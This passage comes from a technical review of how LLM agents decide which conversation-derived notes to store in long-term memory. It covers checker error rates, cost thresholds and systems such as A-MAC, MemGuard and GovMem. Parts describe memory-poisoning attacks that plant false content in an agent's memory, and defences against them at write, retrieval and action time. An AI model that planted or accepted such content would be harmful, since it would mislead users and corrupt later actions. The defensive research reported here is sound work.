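Even with the list, the false-admission rate ranged from 59.0% for Gemma to 88.5% for Llama. The wider history helped Gemma and Llama keep good notes, but also led both to accept more bad ones. The list cut Gemma's false admissions from 60 to 46 and made almost no difference to Llama's. Qwen's false admissions fell from 66 to 60 across the three methods, which could be due to chance.

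With no check before storage, 20% of the stored notes would be unsupported. The most thorough check would reduce that to about 17% with Qwen, 14% with Gemma and 18% with Llama. Qwen's result relied on a threshold chosen using other conversations. When Qwen instead gave whichever answer was more probable, yes or no, it accepted 96–99% of the unsupported notes.

These figures depend on labels that came mostly from language models. People reviewed a sample and agreed with 96.0% of the labels.

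Label errors of that size would not remove the problem. Even if 16 of the 391 labels (4%) were wrong, and all 16 were for supported notes that Gemma had correctly accepted, its false-admission rate with the list would still be 30 of 62, or 48%. However, the keyword search may have missed evidence elsewhere in the history for some notes, although Liu and Zhao left out those where they knew the search had reached its limit.

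### Why the missing link is hard to see

To find out why models accept these notes, Liu and Zhao wrote 70 sets of examples in which they controlled the evidence. Some notes combined plausible facts from different passages into a relation that no passage established. Qwen rejected only 8.6% of these unsupported notes when it judged each note as a whole, and 11.4% when it also saw the list of the note's claims.

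Qwen's errors came mostly from accepting related facts as support when nothing connected them, rather than from the length of the passages. In a follow-up test, it accepted 88% of the unsupported notes when the passages contained the separate facts. When Liu and Zhao replaced those passages with irrelevant ones of the same length, it accepted only 10% without the list and none with it.

Many good notes also rely on scattered evidence, so a gate cannot solve this by rejecting every note that does. For example, a user may name her employer in one conversation and her job title in another, and a note that combines them can be correct.

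Splitting a note into separate claims makes an unsupported link between them harder to catch. On another set of 512 constructed examples, Liu and Zhao compared several ways of presenting a note to a model. When the models checked each claim separately, Qwen detected 16.5% of the unsupported relations, and Gemma and Llama detected none. When they judged the note as a whole, Qwen detected 60.8%, Gemma 93.7% and Llama 59.5%. "She moved to Boston because of the new job" and "She moved to Boston and has a new job" can produce the same two claims, so a checker that sees only those claims can't tell the notes apart.

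Writing the relation out as another claim to check sometimes helped. Given a compact list of claims and links, Qwen detected 59.5% of unsupported relations and kept 94.9% of the valid notes that needed several passages. Gemma rejected every valid note of that kind when given the same format, so a developer would need to test the format with the model that will run the gate.

High scores on constructed errors may not carry over to real notes. Gemma caught 93.7% of the unsupported relations in the constructed examples, but stored 60 of the 78 unsupported real notes when it judged each note as a whole with the wider history. The real notes contained fewer explicit relations and more subtle changes, such as a plan recorded as a current activity.

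In one round of labelling, Liu and Zhao found that the evidence contradicted only 4 of 631 individual statements. By contrast, Zhang and Li created their corrupted conversation facts by telling a model to contradict the originals directly. Their tests may therefore overestimate how well a gate would detect the errors that writer models usually make.

### Checking more details can reject good notes

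More thorough checking can increase wrongful rejections. Liu and Zhao asked the models to check notes the pair had labelled as supported and to verify extra details at the same time. The extra details were true, and the notes did not change.

The share of good notes Gemma accepted fell from 93.3% to 12.1% with two extra details and to 2.6% with four. With four extra details, Llama's acceptance fell from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's barely changed, from 99.4% to 98.1%, but in the median case its odds of answering "yes" fell by a factor of more than 2,000. With a stricter threshold, Qwen would have rejected far more notes.

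Liu and Zhao interpret this as noise that builds up as a model checks more correct content, but missing evidence could also explain it. They took the extra details from other supported notes in the same conversation without adding evidence for them. If the passages in the prompt did not cover those details, a careful model would have been right to reject the combined list. The test may therefore exaggerate how much extra checking harms good notes when the evidence is complete.

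A gate should check only what the note asserts and provide evidence for each claim. Errors compound across separate claims, which is another reason to keep the list of claims short.

### A faithful record of a false source

Even a gate that stored every note the record supported and no others would have stored the false notes about Claude Mythos and the tenant's misremembered lease date. If 5% of the supported notes repeated a falsehood from their source, 5% of the stored notes would be false.

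Zhang and Li warn that users may treat memory filtered this way as verified, even though the gate has only compared it with a source that may be unreliable. The risk is greatest in areas such as medicine, law and finance, where they advise telling users that the filter does not replace checking against an authoritative source.

Rules about who made a statement can prevent some of these errors. *DyadMem* excludes an assistant's guesses and unsupported summaries, so its rules should have kept the Mythos notes out even though the conversation contained the claim. The rules would not exclude the tenant's mistaken date, because she stated it directly.

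Comparing a new note with older ones may reveal a conflict, but the older note could be the false one. Two notes from the same conversation may also repeat the same mistake, so Liu and Zhao did not count existing memories as independent evidence for new notes drawn from the same history.

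## Deciding what to store

A checker returns a verdict such as "supported" or "not enough evidence", and the admission gate has to turn it into an action. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, most memory systems instead follow a fixed extraction rule, so they store whatever the writer model extracts.

### From verdict to action

A gate can store a candidate memory, reject it, hold it for review, or store it with a label giving its provenance and how far to trust it. The right choice depends on the verdict and on how much harm an error would do.

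| What the check found | Example | Sensible action |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation supports the note, and the user is the authority on it | "The user prefers morning meetings" | Store |
| The conversation supports the note, but nothing has confirmed the fact | "The user's lease ends on 30 June" | Store, labelled "stated by the user; lease not checked" |
| The evidence refutes the note | "Graham Neubig is a professor at MIT" | Reject, or propose the correction as a new candidate |
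| The evidence is insufficient, and an error would be costly | "Alice is an administrator" | Hold for review |

Holding a note for review only works if the note stays out of the agent's prompts until somebody decides whether to keep it. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends quarantining all user-generated content until a trusted process has vetted it. That makes sense where strangers can write to a shared memory, but in a personal assistant it would hold back almost everything, because most notes come from the user.

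Labels should be stored in fields separate from a note's text, because later rewriting tends to remove qualifications from the text. The agents audited in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* sometimes kept a proposal but lost its conditions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes records that include their source, version, sensitivity and date from the time they are written.

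A trust score is harder to get right than a date. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows that a system that judges trust by content gives high scores to confident-sounding falsehoods. Its remedy is to score the source and the content separately, keep the lower score, and apply it to any note derived from the original. If an anonymous web page scores 0.3 as a source and 0.9 for content, the note gets 0.3, and so does a later summary of the note. The research is about deliberate attacks, but a writer model that records hearsay as fact creates the same problem by accident.

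### What a gate does to 1,000 notes

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 notes, each containing one claim, and 50 of them are false. Suppose also that the gate errs as often as FacTool with GPT-4 did on general claims (under "FacTool step by step"), letting through 19.6% of the false ones and rejecting 14.7% of the true ones. It would stop 40 of the false notes and store the other 10. It would also throw away 140 of the 950 true notes. The contamination rate, the share of stored notes that are false, is then

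(0.05 × 0.196) / (0.05 × 0.196 + 0.95 × 0.853) ≈ 1.2%.

Without the gate it would be 5%. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of false notes.

| False notes per 1,000 candidates | False notes stored | True notes lost | Contamination rate | Share of rejected notes that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 145 | 0.2% | 95% |
| 50 | 10 | 140 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 200 | 39 | 118 | 5.4% | 42% |
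| 500 | 98 | 73 | 18.7% | 15% |

When false notes are rare, most of the notes the gate rejects are true. This would happen with any checker that has similar error rates. Having a person review the rejected notes would help. At 50 false notes per 1,000, the reviewer could recover 140 good notes by reading only the 180 rejected ones.

### Setting the threshold

Let *H* be the harm done by storing a false note and *L* the loss from discarding a true one. In the example, the gate keeps out 40 false notes but discards 140 true ones, so it is worth having only if *H* is more than 3.5 times *L*. If 200 of the candidates were false, the gate would be worth having even if *H* were slightly less than *L*. If only 10 were false, *H* would have to be about 18 times *L*.

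The same costs determine how sure a gate should be before it stores a particular note. If the note has probability *p* of being true, storing it costs (1 − *p*)*H* on average and rejecting it costs *pL*. Storing is cheaper when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

If storing a false note is as bad as leaving out a true one, the threshold is 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9.

Review adds a third cost, *R*. If the reviewer is always right, sending a note to review is the cheapest option when *p* is between *R*/*L* and 1 − *R*/*H*. With *H* = 9, *L* = 1 and *R* = 0.3, that range is 0.3 to about 0.97. With the same *H* and *L*, review would never be the cheapest option if *R* were above 0.9.

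These formulas require an actual probability, so a developer would first have to calibrate the model's stated confidence on labelled notes. The harm from a mistake also varies from note to note, so using one threshold for the whole store makes little sense. A wrong note about coffee preferences would lead to the wrong coffee order, while one about administrator rights could expose private files. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, guidance for agent developers from Amazon's cloud business, likewise recommends higher thresholds for safety-critical uses and lower ones for creative work.

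### A score that mixes usefulness with support

A note can be true and still not worth keeping, so some gates judge truth and usefulness together. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, present A-MAC, which gives each candidate a score from 0 to 1:

*S* = *w*₁*U* + *w*₂*C* + *w*₃*N* + *w*₄*R* + *w*₅*T*.

*U* is a model's estimate of how useful the note will be. *C*, which the researchers call confidence, measures how many words the note shares, in the same order, with the conversation. *N* is higher for notes unlike those already stored, and *R* halves about every 69 hours after the user mentions the fact. *T* depends on the type of note, and stable facts such as preferences score higher than passing moods. The weights add up to 1. The researchers chose the weights and the threshold to give the best F1 on labelled conversations.

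Because A-MAC adds its five measures together, a useful note can pass without support. With equal weights, a note that scored 0 for support and 0.8 on the other four measures would score 0.64 overall, above the threshold of 0.55. The word-overlap measure of support is also weak. It would give "Priya is running the Lisbon project" about 0.92 out of 1 against "Priya is not running the Lisbon project". Removing this measure lowered F1 by only 0.015, compared with 0.107 for removing the type of note. A-MAC is therefore mainly a filter for what is worth remembering. A developer who wants it to keep out false notes should make support a separate requirement for every note.

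The published threshold test covers 100 candidates, 36 of them labelled as worth storing. The counts below come from its precision and recall.

| Threshold | Worth storing, and stored (of 36) | Not worth storing, but stored (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 36 | 64 |
| 0.50 | 35 | 58 |
| 0.55 | 34 | 49 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 46 |
| 0.70 | 16 | 26 |

Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.70 removes 18 of the 34 good notes and 23 of the 49 bad ones, which is no better than discarding notes at random. On separate test data, A-MAC had a precision of 0.417, a recall of 0.972 and an F1 of 0.583. Storing every candidate in the threshold test would have an F1 of 0.529, so the improvement is modest. A-MAC's F1 was 0.482 on the personal conversations in the test set and 0.338 on the professional ones, which make up the rest. The F1 for the whole set has to lie between those two numbers, so 0.583 cannot describe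 the same decisions.

### Storing evidence without believing it

A gate that can only store or reject will lose observations that could matter once more evidence arrives. *Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026) presents SAGE-Mem, a system for agents that handle images as well as text, which separates evidence from beliefs. It can record an observation as evidence immediately, but promotes it to a belief only when the support is sufficient, comes from independent sources and conflicts with nothing else.

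Pandey, who works at Mem0, tested the system against attackers who tried to plant false content. On an adversarial version of the LoCoMo conversations, a strict setting kept out all the planted content the test could observe. But the agent's completion score on legitimate tasks during the attacks was 0.460, compared with 0.642 for a system that checked only at retrieval. A variant for web browsing blocked all 388 attempts to overwrite an answer, and its task score was almost the same under attack (0.155) as without one (0.160). That agent failed most of its tasks even when it wasn't attacked, so its score had little room to fall. Across a wider set of five attacks, the share that succeeded in writing to memory fell from 25.5% to 3.7%, while the share that succeeded at retrieval fell only from 56.4% to 36.9%.

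*Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* describes a similar arrangement for long conversations. The system checks text before writing it and sorts it into working memory, summaries, an archive and a "Flagged Bin" for contested content. The developers report fewer false memories and better answers. For example, if two accounts of a lease date conflict, both can stay in the bin until the tenant finds the contract. The bin only helps if the agent or a person goes back to it, because content left there is effectively rejected.

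### Keeping the verdict with the note

Most gates discard their verdict once they have acted on it. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stores it with the note. The system is designed for agents that work in terminals, code repositories and websites, and its notes are lessons from past tasks, such as how to run a project's tests. After each task, a model scores the agent's work from 1 to 5 on whether it finished the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the steps were valid and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. In doubtful cases, the model scores the same log up to twice more, once focusing on the evidence and once on what could have gone wrong.

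MemGuard stores each lesson with the combined score, a confidence value, a label and the time of the check. A lesson becomes active only if its score is at least 0.70 and its confidence at least 0.60. Otherwise MemGuard rejects it, keeps it as provisional, or turns it into a warning. In one example, an agent filtered a table, edited the first row and saw a confirmation message, but never checked that it had the right row. The lesson became "verify table-row identity after sorting". The stored values later help determine which lessons the agent retrieves, which one takes priority when lessons conflict, and which ones are archived.

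The researchers compared MemGuard with a version that used the same kind of check once, as a filter. MemGuard did better in all 16 combinations of four benchmarks and four models, by 1.1 to 6.4 percentage points and by about 2.5 on average. An audit of 800 of the checker's decisions found that it had wrongly approved 60 pieces of work. MemGuard's other rules kept 38 of those out of active memory, but the other 22 got through. A larger comparison with the benchmarks' own results found that the checker passed 9.3% of failed tasks as complete. A check on remarks in conversation would probably do worse, because they usually lack the test results and error messages that these tasks leave behind.

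### What people thought of a gate's choices

Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, had people judge the candidates that their gate, GovMem, selected for storage. GovMem handles claims that several agents repeat. Five agents may report the same thing because they all read one outdated file, so GovMem groups reports that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event instead of counting them as separate votes. It then looks for counterevidence, checks where the claim applies, and promotes the claim to memory, rejects it or sends it for review.

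On artificial data built around these problems, GovMem had a contamination rate of 4.0%, compared with 59.7% for counting repetitions. The researchers then tested it on 120 candidates from their own project's logs and reports. People judged 67 safe to store automatically. The counts below are calculated from the published precision, recall and review rates.

| Rule | Safe notes stored (of 67) | Other notes stored (of 53) | Sent for review |
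|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 67 | 53 | 0 |
| Check the source and scope | 66 | 39 | 5 |
| GovMem | 30 | 1 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 65 | 7 | 45 |
| Review every claim whose sources are not independent | 59 | 2 | 59 |

GovMem stored only one bad note but sent more than two-thirds of the candidates to a person for review. A far simpler rule sends every claim without independent sources for review. It stored almost twice as many safe notes as GovMem with less review, and only one more bad note. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem does not beat this rule.

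Their last test had much worse results. They took logs from two public coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and selected 133 high-impact candidates, including 72 that an earlier version of the policy had promoted and 11 that had passed a stricter verification gate. Human reviewers judged none of them safe to store automatically. The reviewers rejected 114, including all 11 from the stricter gate, and marked the other 19 for further review. The gate had wrongly accepted standard test output, file listings, failed edits and the agent's own commentary as proof that a lesson was sound.

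The researchers deliberately picked suspicious and borderline cases from a pool of 361, so the zero does not mean that coding agents never produce a note worth keeping. Many of the rejected notes were useless outside the task that produced them, which the labelling rules counted as unsafe, and not all were false. The 11 out of 11 result is more informative, because those candidates had the strongest case for passing the gate. Qi and colleagues designed a test of whether such notes harm later work but have not run it.

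### Who should check

The model that wrote a note is the easiest checker to use but the least independent. AWS lists relying on the generating model to report its own uncertainty as a mistake, and recommends having a second model compare the output with the original context before storage. When GPT-5.5 did this check in the 120-note test, it kept 65 of the 67 safe notes, but about 10% of the notes it stored were unsafe.

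Ju and colleagues suggested having guardian agents, equipped with tools such as FacTool, check what is written to memory. Qi and colleagues point out that moving the check to another agent does not make its evidence independent. A guardian that reads only the working agent's summary will inherit its errors, so it needs the original messages and tool results.

Researchers have tested several related methods. *GUARDIAN* (2025) represents a discussion among agents as a graph that changes over time and removes parts that look anomalous. With five agents answering multiple-choice exam questions, it reached 60.3% accuracy, compared with 54.2% for SelfCheckGPT, and needed about 6 model calls instead of 20. With three agents, the difference in accuracy was only 0.3 points. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents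 ARGUS, which corrects false information in messages between agents. In *MOSAIC* (2025), a simulated social network, a model acting as fact-checker takes down posts it judges false with at least 90% confidence.

These deal with answers, messages and posts rather than candidate memories, and *GUARDIAN* works from the pattern of the discussion instead of looking facts up. There appears to be no published test of the guardian Ju and colleagues proposed, which would run an outside fact-checking tool on candidate memories, so its error rates are unknown.

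When a note has a testable consequence, running a program is a better check than any model's judgement. *Phronix* (Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) saves what an agent learns as small pieces of code. It stores a piece only if the code compiles and does not duplicate an existing one. When the agent has researched a new approach to a failed task, Phronix marks the approach as working only after measuring it on held-out cases. If the machine lacks software that a test needs, Phronix records the result as "inconclusive" rather than as a failure. The measurement is a stronger safeguard than compiling, which shows only that code is well formed. Neither check would help with a note that code cannot test, such as one about somebody's job.

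The user is usually the best reviewer of facts about themselves. *Always-On Agents* describes a "memory sandbox" that displays an agent's memories as objects the user can edit, delete or share. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, lets software send any request to remember, forget or merge to a reviewer, along with a list of what would change. Its example interface can learn to approve a kind of request automatically after enough consistent decisions. This saves effort, but a new note about where someone works can be wrong even if the previous ten were accurate, so automatic approval is safest where mistakes would do little harm.

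People are an imperfect standard too. The two reviewers in Qi and colleagues' study chose the same label for only 59% of the 133 candidates before they resolved their differences. Most of their disagreements were about whether to reject a note or review it, and they never both chose to store the same candidate.

### Cost and delay

Software can apply a storage rule almost instantly. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system that logs every change, a typical controlled write takes 11 milliseconds. Logging takes up most of that time, and the policy check takes only microseconds. Working out whether the note is true takes far longer. A-MAC takes 2.6 seconds per candidate, and the single model call that estimates usefulness takes up 98% of that. An agent that proposes 50 notes a day would spend a little over two minutes on these checks, and it can run them in the background unless its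 next step depends on the note.

Fact-checking with search costs from about two cents per claim with FacTool to more than a dollar with DeepFact-Eval, so a sensible gate would run the cheap checks first. *MemShield*, which screens notes at retrieval, starts with a free check of who wrote them and when, because coordinated attacks leave traces in that data. It calls a model only for borderline groups of notes.

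Good checks can also save some of the time they take. MemGuard added 5 to 15 seconds per task compared with an agent that had no memory, but it was 6.5 to 19 seconds faster than ReasoningBank, the strongest earlier memory system in the comparison, because its agents took fewer steps. Human attention is the most limited resource. If a personal agent sent the same share of notes for review as GovMem did, a user with 50 candidate notes a day would have to review about 35.

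### Checking at writing or at reading

*The Price of Safety* (2026) divides defences against planted memories into those that run when the agent writes a note, when it retrieves one and just before it acts on one. Researchers disagree about which stage matters most.

Pandey argues for checking notes early because a false note can spread once stored. The agent may merge it into other notes or treat it as support for new ones, and a check at retrieval comes too late to prevent that. Early checking is also easier in one respect, because the source conversation or web page is still available.

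*The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) shows why checking a note when it is written isn't enough. Whether an agent should use a note can depend on the question, which isn't known at that point. A user's old departure date is wrong for an out-of-office reply about an upcoming trip. But if a user asks how the timing of her metformin doses has changed, the agent needs the outdated entries as well as the current one. A check just before the note is used can take account of the question and anything the agent has learned since writing the note.

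Late checks still depend on what the gate recorded earlier. In a test with 72 questions, Wang and colleagues allowed checkers to block at most 1% of the notes needed for an answer. Under that limit, two checkers that saw only the text caught none of the notes they should have excluded. A rule that used recorded details, such as whose note it was and whether a newer one had replaced it, kept the required evidence.

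Storing doubtful notes and warning the agent about them later may not be enough. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested this with 300 questions in which a stored memory conflicted with evidence in the prompt. When the prompt contained the memory word for word, it misled the model 91.7% of the time. Sorting memories under headings that explained how to use them reduced this only to 82–85%. The rate was necessarily zero when the prompt contained no memories.

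Kwon's results were more encouraging. Including the word "probably" in a note sharply reduced wrongful grants of access. The tasks and models were different, but the position of the warning may also matter, because a hedge inside a sentence changes the claim itself, while a heading leaves the claim below it unqualified. Software can also act on a label before the model sees the note. In *PreCoMem* (2026), the memory system uses confidence values internally and gives the answering model only the text and relevant excerpts from the conversation. This keeps prompts simple, but the model cannot tell which beliefs have low confidence values.

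Strict selection loses useful notes when an agent reads from memory, just as it does when the agent writes to it. Liu and Ding's two methods reduced failures across four tasks by 6.7 and 8.8 percentage points, but they also made the model ignore a relevant preference more often, by 7.6 and 5.3 points.

The two stages catch different errors. Removing MemGuard's check at admission lowered Qwen-3.5-Plus's success on a set of web tasks from 58.4% to 52.8%. Removing only the later handling of duplicates, conflicts and outdated lessons lowered it to 52.0%. The other three benchmarks showed the same pattern. A gate should therefore check whether the source supports a note before storing it, and the agent should check whether the note is current and suits the question before using it.

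### Re-checking, expiry and deletion

Some notes contain their own expiry date. "Priya is running the Lisbon project until September" should stop counting as current in October. Others, such as a person's job or a price, need a re-check date based on how quickly such facts change. A single decay rate for the whole store would work badly because a lease date, for example, matters more as it approaches. The agent should check the live record each time it relies on a fact that controls access or money. Doing so would have exposed the outdated administrator notes in Kwon's tests.

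Retiring old notes seems to matter more as a store grows. On a sequence of 2,294 software problems, MemGuard solved no more than ReasoningBank in the first fifth but 5.9 percentage points more in the last fifth. These results come from only two runs of each system, and the comparison does not separate the effect of retiring notes from that of MemGuard's other features.

When a note turns out to be false, the agent also has to find everything that came from the same source. One mistaken answer about Claude Mythos produced three stored notes, and correcting one would have left the other two in place. If each note records the message it came from and any older notes it relied on, software can follow those links to find the whole group. AWS recommends flagging everything the agent wrote in the same session for re-validation, not just the linked notes, and alerting any other agents that share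 the memory. Re-validating these notes is better than deleting them automatically, since some may have independent support or come from an unrelated part of the session.

AWS also advises developers to store the results of each check with the note. Its guidance reflects one vendor's practice, is built around that vendor's products, and includes no error rates. The main check compares an output with a reference text, so it tests whether a note is faithful to that text, not whether it is factual.

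AWS's memory product keeps outdated notes in the store and marks them "INVALID". Anyone investigating an error can then trace how it spread, and the history is still there to answer questions such as how a user's medication has changed. When a user asks the agent to forget something, marking the note is not enough. The agent has to erase the text, any summaries made from it, and any copies in the snapshots and logs that developers keep for undoing mistakes.
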